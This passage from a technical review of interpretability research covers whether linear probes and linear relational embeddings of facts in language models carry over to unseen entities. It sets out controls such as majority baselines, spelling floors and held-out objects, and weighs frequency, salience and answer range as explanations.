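Valer and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models, using sentences instead of named entities. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth, using 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each question. They trained the probe on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. Training used the model's own probabilities, so it required no correct labels.

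The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities *p* and the probe's probabilities *q*:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

The sum is over the allowed answers *y*, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "past" 90% and "present" and "future" 5% each. A probe that gives 83%, 8.5% and 8.5% has a divergence of 0.02, while one that gives 60%, 20% and 20% has a divergence of 0.23. Both give "past" the highest probability, so they score the same on faithfulness.

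For tense, Valer and colleagues found a divergence of 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. The probe usually agreed with both models on the most probable tense, but it reproduced Llama's probabilities much more closely. Gemma tends more than Llama to put nearly all the probability on one option, so the gap may partly reflect how confident the two models are. For comparison, a Llama probe trained on mismatched sentences and probabilities had a divergence of 0.57.

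The LRE came close to the trained probe only on the question of truth. It could not approximate either model's answers about language, tense or subjectivity, although on Llama the trained probe matched the model's answers with an F1 of 0.95 on tense and 0.98 on language. This is the clearest evidence that an LRE can fail on a relation for which a good affine map exists. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the training method, because the probe used thousands of examples and the LRE only five, and their prompts also differed. The results are also limited evidence about relations with many possible objects, because each question had between 2 and 20 allowed answers.

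Rewording a question changed the results only modestly on Llama. At the middle layer, the probe's F1 against the model's answers about language was 0.98 for questions in English, 0.97 in Chinese, 0.95 in Spanish and 0.90 in Italian. For truth, it was 0.93 or 0.94 whether the answers were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". On Gemma, F1 for truth varied between wordings mainly in the early layers and was 0.90 to 0.92 by the middle layer. Each wording had its own newly trained probe, so these results don't test whether a probe transfers between wordings.

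### Reading a fact and changing the answer

In the earlier comparison by Chanin and colleagues, their inverted LRE classified new subjects on Llama-2-7B more accurately than a linear classifier trained in the usual way. On GPT-J, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only two of five random splits of the data, once in favour of each method.

The inverted LRE had a more consistent advantage in changing the model's answers. The researchers subtracted the direction for the true object from the subject representation, added the direction for another object, and checked whether the model now preferred the new answer. With the inverted LRE's directions, this worked 78% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 84% on GPT-J, compared with 69% and 76% for the classifier's directions. The difference was significant in every division of the data on both models.

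Chanin and colleagues warned that a trained classifier may pick up features that merely correlate with the answer. A classifier for trumpeters, for example, might learn to recognise jazz musicians. It would often be right, but moving another musician's representation in that direction might not make the model answer "trumpet". The same concern applies to the newer probes. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, and Valer and colleagues do not test whether their probes can steer a model, leaving that to future work. A high score for a trained probe shows that a linear map can extract the fact, but not that the model uses a similar map to produce its answer.

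In a further experiment, Chanin and colleagues built the LRE from a single example and used it to find a direction for, say, cities in France. Accuracy averaged 31% across relations when the example was itself a French city and 69% when it was a city in another country, so the matrix evidently carried over to objects that it was not built from. The researchers do not know why an example with a different object worked better, though they suspect that it makes the direction less specific to that example. However, the method still needs at least one example with France as the object to find the direction for France, and the researchers excluded relations in which every subject has a different object.

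### Naming the relation instead of the object

In a harder version of their task, Popovič and Färber used a probe to classify 16 relations, still with five examples of each. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The average F1 was between 0.67 and 0.72 on the four models, with large differences between relations. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that were correct.

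| Relation | Different objects in Wikidata | Average links between the two entities | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation of a star | 88 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Singer's voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 94% |
| Original language of a film or show | 783 | 1.00 | 90% |
| What a bridge crosses | 15,572 | 1.09 | 88% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76% |
| Member of an organisation | 79,764 | 1.10 | 69% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 44% |
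| Part of something larger | 576,931 | 1.66 | 40% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40% |

Precision falls as the number of different objects in a relation rises, with a rank correlation of about −0.89 across all 16 relations. The probe never has to produce an object, and it has the same 16 options however many objects a relation has. The difficulty must therefore have a different source than it would for a map that has to return the right person out of hundreds of thousands. Popovič and Färber suggest that relations with many objects may be more generic, which could make them harder for the model itself to recognise in a sentence.

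The third column gives entity connectedness, Popovič and Färber's term for the average number of Wikidata relations that directly link the same two entities. Its rank correlation with precision is about −0.84. If several relations hold between the same two people, the model may represent those relations in overlapping directions, which a linear probe cannot easily separate. Part of the pattern comes from how Wikidata records facts. It links a mother and her child twice, once from each side. The set also includes "mother", "child" and "spouse", which all link family members and may be hard to tell apart for reasons largely unrelated to the number of links. Popovič and Färber acknowledge that the data cannot separate these explanations, because there are only 16 relations and object range and connectedness rise together.

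They also checked whether the probes were just responding to characteristic words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses". Precision was higher for relations whose example sentences shared more vocabulary. But only 5% to 8% of errors fitted the pattern expected if such words had misled the probe, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Word forms, word meanings and facts

For maps that return an object, the clearest difference is between word forms and other relations. Xia and Kalita took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. As the first section described, the matrix alone was almost enough for word forms, but not for word meanings or encyclopedic facts. Adding only a constant vector reproduced word forms poorly, so the maps for those relations depend mostly on the matrix.

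Word forms also come closest to a test of new objects, because almost every plural in the test, like the past tenses in the previous section, was a new object for the map. The plural "teachers" shares most of its meaning with "teacher", so a map can keep most of the subject's vector and change one aspect of it. Relations between people are harder because there is no comparable link between a person and, for example, their mother's name.

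*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports the same division in GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and in RoBERTa and ModernBERT, which are built to represent text rather than generate it. Relations between word forms were almost perfectly linear in these models. Errors were substantially higher for word meanings and encyclopedic facts, especially when one word was related to several others.

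A single affine map gives one output for each subject, so relations that can have more than one correct answer are inherently difficult for it. If a film has three producers, the output can point to one of them or to somewhere in between. Films were the hardest category for Ravfogel and colleagues, and several of their film relations, including genre, producer and lead cast, are of this kind. The small number of films probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since the probes scored higher on programming languages, which had fewer examples.

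## When is success on new entities only apparent?

A probe can score well on new people without reading the relevant fact from the model's hidden states. It may give everyone the same common answer, benefit from a lenient scoring rule, or infer the answer from the spelling of a name. It may also read something less specific than that fact, such as the part of the world a person comes from. Suitable controls can detect each of these problems, and some published scores look much weaker when compared with the control results.

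### One answer for everyone

Rohweder and colleagues ran one of their tests on 100 people from the native-language relation, 69 of whom are French speakers. A map whose matrix is all zeros and whose constant decodes to "French" would ignore the subject and still be right for those 69. A fitted map that scored 75% on the same people would beat this constant answer by only 6 points out of a possible 31. Reporting the majority baseline would reveal this problem. Scoring each language separately would too, because the constant map is right for every French speaker and for none of the other 31 people.

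Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained affine maps for 79 relations on GPT-J, all together in one compact model, and held out 25% of the subjects for testing. The maps scored an average of 0.42 on new subjects, against 0.30 for a majority baseline that always gives the most common object. They beat the baseline on 49 relations, equalled it on 8, and did worse on 22. Of the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, the maps equalled or beat the baseline on 34.

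The average gain of 12 points is about 17% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. This may understate what the maps can read from GPT-J, because Christ and colleagues scored them against the true object, not the model's own answers. The counts of relations above and below the baseline are also uncertain, because some relations are tiny. For example, the 6 results of mixing a colour with blue and the 11 names for grown animals leave only two or three test subjects each. Beating the baseline also means little where every subject has a different object. Always naming the same capital is right for one country in 24, so a map can beat this baseline and still be wrong most of the time.

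A more direct check for an LRE is to delete the subject term and decode the anchor alone. Rohweder and colleagues did this on OLMo-3-7B. The complete map gave the right sport for 22 of 24 athletes, while the anchor alone gave it for 6. For the athletes' playing positions, the complete map was right for 19 and the anchor alone for 7. For the capitals of 22 countries, the figures were 12 and 0. In these relations, most of the correct answers depend on the subject.

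A small set of possible answers makes success easier even if no single answer dominates. The dataset's 947 landmarks are spread over only five continents, and the map matched OLMo-3-7B on 92% of the landmarks tested. Rohweder and colleagues predicted each relation's score from how readily the model brings up the answer when the prompt says only that the subject "is known for" something. The continent of a landmark, the gender of a name and the university a person attended all scored 24 to 29 points above the prediction. They attribute this to the map only having to choose among a handful of answers. Default answers for entities the model does not know, which a later section covers, have a similar effect.

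### Answers that begin with the same token

Most studies count an answer as correct if its first token is correct. In the university relation, 29 of the 69 different objects begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people, or 59%, and the LRE's faithfulness on this relation was also 59%. Always answering "University" would have scored the same, so the score is no evidence that the LRE distinguishes one person's university from another's.

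Rohweder and colleagues calculated the share of each relation's distinct objects whose first token also begins another object. This share exceeds 25% in 6 of the 47 relations and is highest for mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%). Overlap alone does not guarantee a high score. The map failed on nearly all the names of mothers, which share many different first tokens, none as common as "University".

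Numbers can produce a more extreme error. The relations for a president's year of birth and year of election initially had a faithfulness of 100%. But the model's tokeniser splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the map matched the model only in predicting the space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. These scores still overstate success, because a first token such as "174" identifies only the decade.

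The rule can also count good answers as wrong. In the test with 22 countries, "Delhi" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "New Delhi", while "N" alone counted as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers, but they did not test a way of doing so. This is not straightforward, because the map's output approximates a state that the model uses to choose the next token, and that state may hold little information about later tokens. At a minimum, the majority baseline should follow the same rule as the score. For universities, this means comparing the map with the most common first token, not the most common university.

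### Memorised words and random labels

In 2015, Levy and colleagues described a related problem in classifiers that decide whether a relation holds between two words. The classifiers learned which words are typical objects of the relation, not whether the relation held. For example, a classifier might accept "animal" as the category of almost anything because "animal" is so often a category.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise by itself. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. In the control task, researchers give every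 distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scored 95% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 25 points, and much of the 95% could be memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on this task.

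Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a response to doubts about high probe accuracy. But it can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones, and so appeared to be the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the method's assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe, not from the representation.

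The original control task can detect memorisation only when the same words occur in both the training and the test data. If every test subject is new, the control probe can only guess the random labels, however much it has memorised. A subject-disjoint split already excludes this kind of memorisation, so high selectivity on such a split adds little to the comparison with a constant answer.

Shuffling the real answers gives a similar comparison. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested probes that predict the locations of cities. It reassigned the locations at random and retrained the probe, repeated this ten times, and reported how far the real probe's error was below the average error of the probes trained on shuffled locations.

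Shuffling labels within groups is a more informative control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

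The same idea would work for relations. To test a probe for native language, one could shuffle the languages among people from the same country and retrain the probe. If the score on new people hardly fell, the probe would have been detecting their country.

Popovič and Färber found that few of their probes' errors were consistent with relying on characteristic words. This finding covers only wrong answers, and a cue such as "bridge" will often lead to the right one. Across all answers, a token's contribution to the probe's decision had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with how characteristic the token was of the chosen relation. However, just under half of the evidence for that relation came from characteristic tokens, so it remains uncertain how much word cues influence correct answers.

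### What a name gives away

A name may contain its own answer, and some of the clearest evidence of this comes from probes that predict numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2 models at the last token of a name. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, the death years of historical figures, and the dates of songs, films, books and headlines. On new places from around the world, they reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion one, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average value.

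In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) asked how much of this can be predicted without a language model. He trained predictors only on the two- to four-character sequences in each name, using the same training and test split, and calls the result a floor.

| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
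| Location of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

To compare the rows, Garg calculates how much of the available room above the floor a probe has gained:

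share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, set to 1 here. For places worldwide, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model closes about 70% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, so the hidden states contain most of the information that spelling leaves out. For New York City, where names often include boroughs and numbers, the smaller model's probe scores below the floor and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error. These scores are therefore no evidence that the models have a map of the city. The shares of the gap are approximate, since a stronger spelling-based predictor would raise the floor.

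The floor also depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. The entertainment titles include the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator in the same set, so a predictor could not learn King's dates from some of his books and apply them to others. Garg suggests this may be why the floor is only 0.16. Few relational probing studies report such a floor, although the layer-0 scores of Ravfogel and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

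*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a more demanding comparison, with older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for locations. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which identify the right place or person even when a name is ambiguous, reached 0.79 for locations and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B reached about 0.90 for locations and 0.82 for year of death.

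These vectors hold real information about each entity, unlike spelling, which is a superficial cue. They come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The comparison shows that a probe can do well on new entities using little more than word associations. But the comparison also understates the language model's advantage, because half of the predictions from Llama-2-7B were within about 760 km of the true location, while half of those from the article vectors were within 2,450 km.

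### Settings chosen on the test subjects

When Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the subjects they scored, they picked from 36 combinations for each relation. The size of the relation affects how much this can raise a score. The capital relation had only eight countries left for testing, because the other 16 had served as examples in the prompt or in the fitting.

Suppose the map's true rate of agreement with the model were 60% at every setting. A given setting would then agree with the model on at least seven of the eight countries about 11% of the time. If the 36 settings were independent, at least one would do so 98% of the time, and the researchers would report a faithfulness of 88% or more. In practice, neighbouring settings give similar results, so the inflation is smaller. In a relation with 900 test subjects, the same procedure would raise the reported faithfulness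 by only about 3 points.

The remedy is to choose settings, such as the layer, using subjects that are not in the test set. Barenholtz chose the layer using part of the training data. For his hardest tests, he fixed it in advance at 60% of the model's depth.

### Holding out answers as well as subjects

The previous section suggested leaving everyone born in Lyon out of the fitting data. This is an object-disjoint split, in which no object being tested appears in the fitting data. A probe that can only sort new subjects into answers it has already seen would get everyone born in Lyon wrong. If every subject in a relation has its own object, as with countries and their capitals, any split by subject is also object-disjoint. For other relations, researchers can report separate scores for objects that did and did not occur in the fitting data, without running a new experiment.

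A map could fail this test even if the model encodes the new birthplace in the same way as others. Christ and colleagues train the map to give the correct token a high probability at the expense of all others. If "Lyon" is never correct during training, the map learns to give it a low probability for everyone, which could include people born there.

For places and dates, researchers can hold out a whole region of the answer space. Gurnee and Tegmark did this because they saw a weakness in their own result. If a model has a separate feature for each country, a probe can weight each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would then put every French town at the latitude of central France. The geography would come from the probe's training data, and the model would represent only which country each town is in.

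Barenholtz tested this shortcut by giving every place the average coordinates of its true country, which produced an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, the probe's predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The hidden states contain somewhat more information about position within countries than this probe recovered. After Barenholtz removed from them everything that a country label could predict, a newly trained probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

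Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This share is 0.5 for random predictions.

| Test on Llama-2-7B | Error when the group is in the training data | Error when the group is left out |
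|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, by country | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| Places in New York City, by borough | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Historical figures, by century | 0.129 | 0.133 |

For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents space itself, and noted that features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. For New York City, the result was close to chance, consistent with Garg's finding about spelling.

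Barenholtz used larger blocks. When he held out one continent at a time, R² was below zero for every representation he tested, including Llama-2-7B, so predicting the average position of the held-out places would have been more accurate. The two results are compatible because a missing country still has neighbours in the training data, while a missing continent has few. R² is also lower when a prediction has the right layout in the wrong place. Results for dates were slightly better. With a fifth of the death years missing, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and below zero for the fixed vectors.

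### The minimum set of controls

A claim that a probe transfers to new entities needs at least these controls:

1. Three separate sets of subjects, for fitting the probe, for choosing the layer and other settings, and for the final score.
2. The score of a constant answer for each relation, under the same scoring rule as the probe, along with the number of test subjects.
3. A check on what the first token distinguishes, or a score based on complete answers.
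4. A floor from the name alone, such as its spelling or its token embeddings, on the same split.
5. Separate scores for objects that did and did not occur in the fitting data or, for places and dates, a test on a region that was missing from it.
6. A shuffle within groups if the answer largely follows from a coarser property, such as a person's country.

A probe that meets the first four conditions but fails on new objects can still sort new entities into known answers, and the claim should be limited to that.

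## Why do some relations carry over to new entities and others not?

Large differences between relations remain even with good controls. On OLMo-3-7B, the LRE matches the model's answer for 95% of athletes' sports but only 5% of company CEOs. Researchers have proposed three explanations: how often the training text mentions the facts, how readily the model associates the answer with the subject's name, and how many possible answers there are. Each predicts LRE scores to some extent, but they overlap, and none of the studies varied one while holding the others fixed.

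Most of this evidence concerns LREs only, and a low LRE score does not by itself show that the model encodes a relation non-linearly.

### How often the training text mentions the fact

Merullo and colleagues tested whether LREs work better for facts that appear often in training. They used the factual relations of Hernandez and colleagues on GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and object appear together, for example "Miles Davis" and "trumpet". For the OLMo models, they counted within the sequences of text that the models processed, so they could calculate the total at any point in training.

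Merullo and colleagues mainly measured an LRE's quality by its causality, the share of edits that succeeded. In OLMo-7B, causality correlated more strongly with a relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 90% for relations with more than 1,097 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, but they caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

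They also tested versions of the OLMo models saved during training, after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations above the threshold usually had good maps even in the earliest versions. A relation has the same possible answers throughout training, so the number of answers cannot explain why its map improves.

A model can also answer correctly for most entities in a relation without having a good linear map for that relation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but only 44% of the edits for this relation worked. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training set.

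Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link between training frequency and faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B. For each of 28 relations, they compared the LRE's faithfulness with the average number of training documents that mention the subject, the object, or both.

| Frequency measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 |
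| Documents that mention both | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also mention the object | 0.45 |
| Share of the object's documents that also mention the subject | −0.41 |

This is compatible with the earlier study, because the two measured different things. For a country's currency, for example, Hernandez and colleagues reported a causality of 98% on GPT-J but a faithfulness of 58%. The two studies' counts also differ. A document counts if it mentions both names, however far apart, so a long one may count without stating the fact. Rohweder and colleagues call their results exploratory and did not adjust them for the number of measures they tried.

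The object's frequency was the best single predictor among the measures in the table, but part of its effect may come from the number of possible answers. When many subjects share a few objects, those objects tend to be common words, such as "French" or "guitar", whereas most are rare names when every subject has a different object, as with people's mothers.

Some evidence suggests that frequency also matters within a relation. In the test on the capitals of 22 countries, the LRE was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes included giving Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco. These numbers are small, and a larger test by Merullo and colleagues gave weaker support. They trained a model to use LRE scores for individual facts to predict how often names appear in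 the language model's training text, then tested it on relations left out of its own training. It estimated the object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but its estimates of how often the subject and object appear together were little better than always predicting the average.

### How readily the name evokes the answer

Frequency may matter because it affects which facts the model associates most strongly with a name. Rohweder and colleagues tried to measure this association directly, without using the relation. Their method, the entity lens, works as follows for a person:

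1. Take a set of other people as references and put each name into the prompt "[name] is known for".
2. For each reference person, compute the Jacobian, as for an LRE. The researchers used the representation at layer 17, about halfway through the network.
3. Combine these Jacobians with the representation *s* of the person being tested:

   lens output = mean of [*J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)]

4. Apply the decoder head to the result and rank every token in the vocabulary.
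5. Ask the model a question about the person in a separate prompt, such as which sport they play, and find the rank of the model's answer in the lens's list.

The formula is the subject term of an LRE, computed with the neutral prompt instead of the relation's wording. The lens has no anchor and needs no β, because scaling the output doesn't change the ranking. The relation is used only in the last step, to determine which answer to look up.

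A relation's lens score is the negative of the median base-10 logarithm of these ranks. If the answers for three athletes rank 2nd, 20th and 500th, the median rank is 20 and the score is −1.3. The table shows approximate median ranks calculated from the published scores.

| Relation | Median rank of the model's answer | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 3 | 89% |
| Capital of a country | 7 | 88% |
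| Sport a person plays | 17 | 95% |
| Person's native language | 49 | 92% |
| Continent of a landmark | 270 | 92% |
| Person's occupation | 550 | 71% |
| Person's father | 5,100 | 7% |
| Company headquarters | 17,000 | 54% |
| Company CEO | 32,000 | 5% |

Across the 28 relations, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, so what the model tends to output about the subjects in general predicts fairly well which relations an LRE will handle. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that salience explains much of the variation. On their view, an LRE works to the extent that the subject's representation evokes the answer before any question is asked.

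They checked whether other properties could explain the correlation. Controlling for the average number of subjects per object raised it slightly, to 0.76. Controlling for how probable the answer's first token is after generic text left it about the same, and controlling for both gave 0.78. Because 11 of the 28 relations are about people, they also left out each type of subject in turn, and the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80.

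The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 28 relations. For 28 independent cases, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.87, and these relations are not independent, since many share the same people or countries. The result also depends heavily on two relations, since the correlation would have been 0.42 if the researchers had not corrected the scoring error for presidents' years of birth and election. They did not test whether the lens predicts faithfulness significantly better than the object's frequency does.

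The correlation may also be too high because the researchers chose the LRE settings using the same subjects they scored, which inflates scores most for small relations. Several of the smallest relations, including the capitals and languages of countries, have some of the highest lens scores. According to the paper, the scores also include the subjects in the prompt and those used to fit the map, although a note to the results describes the smallest relations as having fewer than ten test items. The LRE scores in this comparison therefore don't cleanly measure performance on new subjects.

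The choice of reference people can also affect the lens, because subtracting *s*ᵢ removes whatever the person has in common with the references. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 with eight references who spoke other languages to 665 with eight who spoke French. A simpler version of the lens, which averages *J*ᵢ*s* without the subtraction, ranked "French" at 64 and 55 with the same two sets. The researchers prefer this version, which had a correlation of 0.77 with faithfulness.

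### Is salience really the cause?

The lens and the LRE both use averaged Jacobians, however, so they could succeed on the same relations because Jacobians approximate the model well for some kinds of subject, regardless of what those subjects evoke.

A check that uses no Jacobians gives some support to salience. For 14 relations, Rohweder and colleagues had the model continue two open-ended prompts, such as "[name] is best known for", and recorded how often the text mentioned the correct object. It named the country for 96% of cities, the sport for 69% of athletes and the father for 11% of people. To validate the lens, they compared these rates with how often it ranked the correct object in its top five, and found a correlation of 0.57. The rates also correlate with LRE faithfulness. The paper does not report that correlation, but its published figures give a value of about 0.70. There are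 clear exceptions, such as the largest city relation, where the model mentioned the correct object for only 21% of countries but LRE faithfulness was 92%.

A harder test is whether salience also explains differences within a relation. If an LRE works because the name evokes the answer, it should work best for the people whose names evoke it most strongly. The evidence for this is weak. When the researchers compared each answer's rank under the lens with its rank under the LRE, the median correlation within relations was only 0.24, with a range from −0.40, for the university a person attended, to 0.66. They attribute this to problems in the data (see the next section), such as answers that begin with "University" and names that the model confuses with those of other entities. These problems could hide a real effect, but until someone repeats the test on better data, the evidence supports salience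 mainly as an explanation of differences between relations.

Frequency may also be a cause of salience. For example, the trumpet may be salient for Miles Davis because the two names appear together so often. If salience depends on how much of the text about a subject concerns the object, the share of the subject's documents that mention the object should predict faithfulness better than the raw number of documents that mention both. On OLMo-3-7B, the two measures correlated about equally well with faithfulness (0.45 and 0.46). Combining the counts of all facts before calculating the share gave a higher correlation, 0.55, so the result depends partly on the method of averaging.

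### Results on other models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on six other models. They also tested the logit lens, an older method that, like the identity baseline, uses only the decoder head and no Jacobian. The table gives each method's rank correlation with LRE faithfulness.

| Model | Entity lens | Entity lens without subtraction | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
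| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The correlation for the entity lens is positive in every model. It is highest in OLMo 3, for which the researchers designed the main analysis, and lowest in GPT-J, the source of most of the earlier LRE results. The logit lens did as well or better in three of the seven models, and its correlation was clearly higher in Qwen3 8B. The logit lens also measures what a name evokes without using the relation, so these results do not count against salience. They weaken the objection that the correlation comes only from shared Jacobians, at least for those models. But the extra steps in the entity lens are not always useful, and no single method of measuring salience works well across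 all the models.

The correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt. With the original prompt, it was 0.34 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers traced this to unusually large hidden states when the name is at the start of the input, and adding an empty line before the name raised the correlation to 0.66. Among other prompts, "[name] is" gave 0.24 and "Information about [name]:" gave 0.70. Four of the seven models in the table use the prompt with the extra line. The change has a technical reason, but the researchers made it after seeing a low correlation, so the results for these models are weaker confirmation than a test with the prompt fixed in advance.

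### How many possible answers there are

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that LREs fail when a relation has too many possible objects. Their published GPT-J scores broadly support this, with one major exception. The table groups their 46 scored relations by number of possible objects and gives the unweighted average score for each group.

| Number of different objects | Relations | Average faithfulness | Relations above 60% |
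|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 76% | 12 |
| 11 to 50 | 19 | 55% | 5 |
| More than 50, between words | 4 | 89% | 4 |
| More than 50, all others | 9 | 28% | 1 |

The relations between words are antonyms, comparatives, superlatives and past tenses. The only other relation with more than 50 objects and a score above 60% is the university a person attended, which benefits from first-token scoring.

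The relation between a first name and a gender has 19 names and only two possible answers. The anchor can make both answers much more probable than the rest of the vocabulary, so the subject term only has to determine which of the two is more probable. Even if the subject term contributes nothing, always giving the more common answer is right for at least 10 of the 19 names, or 53%. The LRE's faithfulness was also 53% on OLMo-3-7B, and it was 80% on GPT-J, with a standard deviation of 16 points between random draws.

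The gender relation shows how an LRE can appear faithful even when the answer isn't salient, since people are not usually "known for" their gender. The model's exact answer ranked so low under the entity lens that the paper's fitted line predicted a faithfulness of only about 24%. But this comparison depends on the scoring. The paper's full results list a much better lens score for gender, apparently because any word that indicates the right gender counts as correct. With that score, the LRE does much worse than the line predicts.

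The relation between a person and their father is at the other extreme. The dataset has 968 different fathers for 991 people, so knowing one person's father is almost no help with the next. The lens score predicts a faithfulness of about 45%, but the actual faithfulness is 7%. More generally, LREs did better than the lens predicted when many subjects shared each object and worse when few did, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

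The difficulty can grow quickly with the number of possible answers. Under GPT-J's tokeniser, the 968 fathers' names have 400 different first tokens. Suppose a map scores the correct token above any one wrong token 99% of the time. With two possible answers, it would be right 99% of the time. With 400, it would have to score the correct token above 399 others, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, but a map can still contain a lot of information about someone's father and almost never rank the right name first.

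Object range can't be the whole explanation, because the LRE handled one kind of word form, past tenses, well on GPT-J even though every verb has a different one. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* found that relations were more likely to be linear when each word had exactly one counterpart. Such relations have as many objects as subjects, so a wide range evidently does not prevent a linear encoding. The company-CEO relation shows that one-to-one pairing is not enough to produce a linear encoding, since nearly every company in the dataset has its own CEO.

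A small range does not guarantee success, as the LRE results showed for instruments on GPT-J and for tense in Valer and colleagues' tests. Wide-range relations may also differ in other ways, since Popovič and Färber found them harder even for a probe that did not have to pick an object.

The number of objects in a dataset is also an imperfect measure of how many possible answers an LRE has, because its output is always selected from the whole vocabulary. If researchers tested an LRE on only 24 people and their fathers, the dataset would contain at most 24 objects, as it does for capitals, but the task would be no easier. The high score for capitals therefore needs a further explanation, and frequency and salience are both possible.

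### How to separate the explanations

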